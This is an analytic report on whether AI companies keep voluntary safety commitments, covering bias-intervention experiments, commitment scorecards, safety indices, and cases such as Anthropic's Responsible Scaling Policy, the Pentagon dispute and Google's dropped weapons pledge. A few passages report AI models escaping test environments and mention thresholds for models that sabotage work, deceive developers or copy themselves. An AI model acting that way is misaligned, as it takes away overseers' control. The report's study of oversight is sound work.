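Some researchers have tested more specific help for people who build AI models. Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) compare purely technical remedies for bias to making a safer cigarette when the aim should be to help smokers quit. Behavioural interventions are meant to change data scientists' habits instead.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the largest experiment earlier, in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, to predict people's mathematical ability from the details on a job application. One group got data that represented the population poorly, and another got better data. Two more groups got the poor data with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

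The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and the group given the guide produced worse algorithms overall than the group given only the reminder. Better data helped most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. An employer who wants fairer models might therefore do more good by paying for better data than by sending reminders.

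The timing of a warning may matter too. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024), 51 data scientists built a model to approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The invented data recorded approvals for 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. Software warned one group about problems as they worked, for example when a column recorded race or gender. A second group got the warnings only near the end, and a third got none.

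| Warnings | Used race or gender in the final model | Used postcode, which can stand in for race | Uncomfortable with real-world use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Throughout | 5 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Only near the end | 11 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 |

The people who got the software's warnings late were the most uneasy about their models, yet most of them left race or gender in. One explained that the warnings "only popped up at the end". If this pattern holds in companies, a review just before release may worry developers more than it changes their models. Early warnings also did more to reduce the use of race and gender, the obvious problem, than the use of postcodes, a subtler one, which hardly fell.

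With 17 people in each group, the calculation used for the ACM experiment puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 48 percentage points, and the fall from 12 people to 5 is 41 points. Harrison and colleagues accordingly ran no significance tests between the groups and warn against generalising from the proportions. They rely partly on participants' own accounts, in which several people credited the warnings for specific changes.

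*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared motivation with practical help in a still smaller experiment. Twelve experienced data scientists each built one model without help. For a second model, six first read a short passage about unfair lending or a similar problem, and the other six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures bias. The researchers counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as examining results for different groups.

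The average rose from 2.8 to 5.7 among those who read the passage, and from 3.7 to about 8 with the toolkit. The researchers also measured how many times as often a model's positive predictions were wrong for the disadvantaged group as for others, where 1 means equally often. This ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit. It fell from 2.05 to 1.65 with the passage, but that drop could easily be chance. The passage motivated people to do more of the recommended things, but did not clearly make their models fairer.

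Everyone did the unaided task first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted once they saw a passage or toolkit about fairness. And the toolkit performs some of the practices that counted towards the score, so a higher score with it is partly automatic.

### What a better experiment would measure

Such experiments are rare. Only two of the 161 studies of practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues were controlled experiments. Several newer experiments measure whether people notice a harm, not whether they act on it. *Farsight* (2024), for example, tested a warning tool with 42 people at a large American technology company to see how well they could anticipate harms, but a developer can anticipate harms and still release the product unchanged.

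A better experiment would compare at least four conditions: no mention of ethics, a general statement of values, a detailed code, and a code backed by someone who can stop the work. The last would show whether the text matters or only the authority behind it. Participants would build something under a deadline and be rewarded for finishing, so they would have a reason to ignore the code. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a better decision. They could test the finished product for bias or security flaws, and record whether anyone reported a problem or asked for more time. Cowgill and colleagues came closest to this by checking the engineers' predictions against real test scores.

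Large companies could run such an experiment more cheaply than universities. A company introducing a new checklist could choose at random which teams got it first, then compare their products with those of the teams still waiting. Randomising whole teams would keep colleagues from sharing the checklist but would require more participants. Researchers could return a year later, after the novelty had worn off and managers had stopped asking about it, to see who still used the checklist.

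## Do companies keep the promises they make in public?

By the end of 2024, the 16 AI companies that signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments had published evidence of keeping only about half of what they promised, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The companies may have broken some of the remaining promises and kept others without saying so. Outsiders rely heavily on such scorecards to check voluntary commitments, but scorecards measure what companies disclose much better than what they do.

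### How a vague promise becomes a score

The eight commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They scored 16 companies on every indicator. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

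The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation the scoring required. It committed companies in general terms to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks. The researchers turned the first four items into indicators and wrote a scoring rule for each. For example, to earn the trust and safety point, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

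| Indicator | Companies that earned the point | Example that earned it | Example that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Google's team reviews products before launch | OpenAI described a safety committee but no such team |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 of 16 | Microsoft released safety tools | Adobe's research concerned fairness |
| Advance privacy | 10 of 16 | Apple built a system for processing AI requests privately | The team found no evidence for Anthropic |
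| Protect children | 11 of 16 | Meta works with two child-protection organisations | The team found no evidence for Nvidia |

The scoring worked against Adobe. The commitment's title mentions research on harmful bias and discrimination, but none of the four indicators covers it, and Wang and colleagues did not count fairness research as safety research. The scoring was more generous to Meta, which earned the point for protecting children even though, as they note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. They doubt that commitments this vague mean much.

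Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers disagreed on the other 117, or about seven per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

### What the 16 companies scored

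OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. Together the companies earned 256 points:

256 ÷ 480 = 53.3%

In another version of the study, Wang and colleagues give the average as 52%, which makes no practical difference.

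Companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. The study's summary puts the average at 17%, with 11 companies on zero, while its detailed results put it at 23%:

8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%
11 ÷ 48 = 22.9%

The three extra points come from Palantir, which the team gave full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not build frontier models. The lower figure counts Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero.

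Default points had a larger effect on the promise to label AI-generated sound and images, where the average score was 92%. Eight companies received all four points because their main models produced neither sound nor images. Including Palantir's three, companies received at least 35 of their 256 points for promises that did not apply to them. Excluding those 35 points, they earned 221 of a possible 445, or just under half.

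The weighting also affects the results. Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment to public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, which has two. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft takes third place from Google.

Some indicators were easy to satisfy. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway, and all 16 earned a point for joining the US government's AI safety consortium. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the team did not count it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. The team was stricter here than it had been with Meta, which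 did not lose a point over its encryption.

### Did the promise make companies behave better?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

Forum members score higher partly because they earned two of the points for sharing information largely by belonging to the forum. But removing those two indicators for every company narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it must have another cause.

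More likely, the better-prepared companies signed first. The White House began with several of the leading developers, which already had safety staff and experience of publishing test results. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 belong to the forum, so the effects of signing early and of membership are almost impossible to separate. The exception, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. But it is only one company, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

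Companies earned some of the points for things they had done before they signed the commitments. The team searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI earned credit for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, which it had announced in April 2023. Adobe earned a point for an alliance on labelling digital content that it had founded in 2019. The commitments cannot have caused either action, though they may have made both harder to abandon later.

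Wang and colleagues studied only signatories and scored each one once, so their results cannot show whether the commitments constrained anyone. A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to the companies as they were in June 2023 and to similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

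### Why a zero may not mean a broken promise

A company could keep a promise and still score zero if it did not disclose enough. Apple described red-teaming its models but earned no point for internal red-teaming because it did not list the risks it tested for. Nvidia sells security software but scored zero on detecting insider threats because it did not clearly state that it used such software itself. IBM lost points on model weights for much the same reason.

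Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies that made such prominent promises, and that say they favour transparency, should show how they keep them. This is a fair standard for public trust, but a company's failure to publish is not evidence that it failed to act.

Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since describing in detail how they guard their models could help a thief. However, at least one developer satisfied each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can probably disclose something without much danger. The zeros for Meta and IBM matter less because anyone can download the weights of the models on which the team scored them, so theft was a concern only before release.

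### Why a point may not mean a kept promise

OpenAI received full marks for its bug bounty. But in July 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, though the commitment covered them, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement as evidence that the programme did include model problems. The final score does not show this dispute.

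Yes-or-no indicators also hide differences in quality. A company that rushes its tests can earn the same point for red-teaming as one that takes months. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the paper. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, objected that outsiders do not know what companies test for or what they find.

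In their replies, the companies tend to defend a looser reading of what they promised. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically, but said it did test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable partial substitute, but it is not the test Meta had promised to give "significant attention". Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the commitments had served as a foundation for work with governments, which may well be true but does not address whether Amazon kept them.

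Eight companies, including these two, published reports on their own progress, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta, for example, counted its published model documents as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the team gave credit only for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty but did not specify that it covered AI. The team praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each commitment to the actions the company has taken. The page makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, but the company still decides what to include.

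### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, avoids some of these difficulties because it measures only disclosure. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, risks and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were least open about training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after a model's release.

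The 13 companies fell into three groups, with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency, or at least makes it hard to measure. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it added new ones on how developers acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Harder indicators or a different group of companies could lower the average even if no company became more secretive. The change in companies does not affect Meta's score, but the change in indicators does. Researchers could isolate the trend by comparing only the companies that appeared in both years, using only the indicators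 that stayed the same.

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports in 2025, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In 2024, developers' reports to the index revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is unusually good evidence that outside pressure changed what companies did, because the researchers had requested those reports. But the change was limited to disclosure, and companies could improve their scores without making their models safer.

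Customers may have a similar influence. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. A bank that buys an AI model may need to know where its data came from, while most users of a free chatbot never ask. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The gap between business models suggests that a company's customers affect that choice.

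A company can be very open about how it made a model without describing how it tested or secured that model. IBM led the transparency index in 2025, but it had earlier earned 53% on the White House commitments, with no points for red-teaming or for protecting model weights.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades companies on safety about twice a year. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public sources and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

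| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
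| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The top grade has changed little since the first edition in 2024. Anthropic led that edition with a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

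Letter grades make small differences look important. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. It would have kept its C+ if it had scored about an eighth of a grade point higher in one of the six areas. The summer edition also added indicators on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct had not changed.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part is one of the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not respond, and that it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing response probably explains only part of the fall, because the experts also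 found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The index only partly measures whether companies keep their promises. Some indicators reward companies for making commitments, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject such a ban and still keep every promise it had made.

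Other parts of the index measure conduct more directly. One area uses models' results on public safety benchmarks. The experts also compared leaders' statements with their companies' actions, and concluded that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on legislation. They also criticised four leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

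The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It does not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose too little. It also says that outsiders often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

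The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published policies around that time. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories, so ten of the 16 had published a policy, if xAI's draft counts. The list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu AI or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

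A published framework can still fall short of what a company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that compared the policies with the commitments, found that most signatories had not fully met them. It named Meta and xAI among these, although both appear on METR's list, which recorded only whether a policy existed. The Midas Project also judged the policies' contents. Those judgements are more open to dispute, but they matter more because a company can publish a very weak policy on time.

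The Midas Project, a watchdog, also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing specific severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. Its director, Tyler Johnston, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and urged companies to follow through.

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The experts still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The companies were also approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so the voluntary promise may not fully explain the improvement.

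Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. This is a clear broken promise because nobody has to judge a framework's quality to establish it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they were not among the 16 companies that promised to. The AI Safety Index lowers the grades of all three for the same omission, so the grades alone do not show which company broke a promise.

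### Testing the models themselves

Researchers can test companies' products instead of relying on the companies' accounts. An independent tracker released in December 2026 measures how leading models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between the models, with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, doing worst.

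Outsiders could use results like these to identify a company that publishes an excellent safety policy but sells a dangerous model, and to credit one that tests carefully but publishes little. But testing a model can't check many other promises, including those about who can copy its weights, whether the company warned a government about a risk, and whether the safety team had any authority. To check those, outsiders would need access to the company's records and staff.

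## Have voluntary commitments delayed or stopped anything?

Voluntary commitments have led companies to add safeguards to some models, but the delays and limited releases of 2026 came mainly from decisions that no written commitment required. Companies have also loosened several of the promises most likely to stop a model or a contract.

The most useful cases are those where a company would have had to lose money or its lead over a rival to keep a promise. Many of them involve Anthropic. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, found that Anthropic has published more versions of its framework than any other developer, so its decisions are easier to examine.

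### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises a stated response if a model has it. Anthropic (2026) says it built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on this principle in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

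One of its thresholds concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

To determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff test it, write a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

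The required response is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, bug bounties, and security controls against the theft of model weights. Anthropic promises to keep these protections at least as strong as they are now.

The policy has four thresholds:

| If a model can | Anthropic plans to | It recommends that every frontier developer |
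|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument to a higher standard, covering well-funded groups |
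| Sabotage important work, where people rely on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate the work of top research teams, especially in AI | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and improve its testing | Show that even state-backed attackers and malicious insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe |

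Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Crossing a threshold therefore still triggers work at Anthropic, but no longer triggers an automatic halt if that work falls short of the recommended standard.

The evaluation is often the weakest step. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

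The threshold for automated research is even harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined improvement is:

3 × 3 = 9

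At double the speed, one year would bring two normal years of progress:

9 × 9 = 81

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Anthropic's threshold is similar to this measure, but it covers overall capabilities, and its baseline is the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it judges for itself whether the threshold has been met.

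### Safeguards that a written promise produced

The clearest effect of an if-then commitment came in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections. Under its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It could not establish whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it added the safeguards as a precaution.

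Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers "in order to comply" with this standard. If so, the commitment constrained the company by making it spend money on safeguards it would otherwise have built later or less well. The evidence is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in showing that its policy worked. Anthropic also describes the costs as reasonable and mentions no launch that the requirement delayed.

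Several other companies took similar steps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that multiple developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Some of these companies had published if-then commitments. But a company that feared lawsuits or a public scandal would have had reason to add the same safeguards without such a commitment.

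### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. In the system card, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". The main concern was hacking. According to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

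Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was justified because the software industry needed time to prepare.

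Anthropic had a commercial incentive to sell the model widely while it was ahead of its rivals, and it gave up some of that revenue for a short time. In June it released an even more capable model in two versions. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. In October the company let qualifying security professionals apply to its programme for advanced cyber work.

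Anthropic's system card states that the company did not withhold the model from general release because of the RSP's requirements. None of the policy's four thresholds deals with hacking as such. One could conclude that the policy failed to restrict a model Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to sell freely. A kinder view is that no written policy can foresee every danger, and that Anthropic showed good judgement about one its policy did not cover.

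Both views are reasonable, but under either one, the limited release is not evidence that a voluntary commitment constrains a developer. Anthropic could sell its next model of this kind to everyone without breaking any promise about hacking in the RSP. Caution also had some commercial advantages, because the restriction attracted enormous attention and the partners included some of the largest potential customers in the world.

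### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. According to ABC News, the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give staff time to improve security and alignment. It would last at least six weeks and could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

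CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing the model. It also quotes Amodei on two other steps Anthropic had taken, pausing the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough and limiting employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. These appear to be separate decisions about different stages of development, though the coverage partly conflates them.

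Anthropic's policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet reached the same standard. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

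Amodei said the aim of the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and did not attribute it to an incident or a crossed threshold. The decision therefore looks like a judgement made separately from the policy, though the policy may have made a pause easier for managers to imagine and defend.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest sacrifice, since the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but the rise may have had other causes. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

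Anthropic was also under pressure from people concerned about safety. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, Nolan reports, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. A public delay was a good way to respond to both. But Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which is expensive and would be odd to do for appearances alone.

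In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. The November delay is hard to classify because nobody outside the company knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" might be able to find out.

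### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the American military cost it more and was easier for outsiders to see. Its contracts with the Department of War did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. These limits were part of the company's usage rules, which are separate from the RSP.

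In January 2026, the department's strategy memo called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. In February, the department told Anthropic to accept those terms or lose the department's business, which included a contract worth up to $200 million. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

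In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused. He accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he was concerned that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

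The department replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic challenged the label in court in March.

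The written limits gave Anthropic a definite position to defend, and the dispute arose because the department wanted them removed. But Anthropic could have rewritten its rules at any time and kept the business it gave up, so the outcome also depended on its leaders deciding that the limits were worth the loss.

The refusal did not by itself prevent the two uses. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said the agreement contained similar protections. If those protections are weaker, the department could get around the refusal just by changing suppliers.

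### Google drops its pledge on weapons

In 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The pledge seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. That alone might have ruled Google out, which weakens the case as evidence. A few days before it published the principles, Google had told staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, so that decision is not evidence that the written pledge had an effect.

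In February 2025 Google removed its entire list of AI uses that it would refuse. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but does not name any use it will refuse.

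Google could have kept its 2018 pledge to turn down weapons contracts and remained one of the richest companies in the world. Its leaders decided that the pledge was no longer right, or no longer worth the lost business. People who believe democracies need the best available weapons may welcome that decision, but it shows how little protection the pledge gave once Google's leaders changed their minds.

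### OpenAI and its rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

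The reasoning is that a strict safeguard on one product does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fair for some risks. If a rival's chatbot already provides instructions for a weapon, refusing to give them may protect few people. The argument is weaker for dangers that grow with each additional system, such as models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend.

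The clause makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor. That does not mean OpenAI has used the clause to lower a safeguard, and the company disclosed the change, which Zhu notes was one of twelve items in the published list of changes. The list left out another loosening. The earlier framework promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, while the new one has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation.

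OpenAI staff reportedly gave warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face incident, named after a website that hosts AI models. A company that ignores a warning breaks a commitment only if it had promised to act on that sort of evidence. If OpenAI's framework covered the danger and managers went ahead anyway, they failed to follow it. If the danger arose in internal testing that the framework did not cover, the framework had a gap. Other companies had such gaps too, since CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments that summer.

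### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic dropped the firmest promise in its safety framework two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the framework's most significant update yet.

Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Version 3.0 of February 2026 removed the promise to delete weights and replaced the promise to pause with the two conditional promises described above, which depend on what Anthropic's competitors have built and how safe they are.

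Those conditions will seldom apply. One condition requires Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead, but Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. The other condition requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

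Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of safeguard alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority attacks is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

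In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold for automated research, if the public version leaves out important information. A later amendment also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, request such reviews.

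The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are explicitly "not hard commitments", but the company has met at least one. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. Anthropic chose the goal, expected to meet it, and judged the result itself. Even so, a non-binding goal with a deadline may produce more visible work than a strict commitment that applies only in a situation that never arises.

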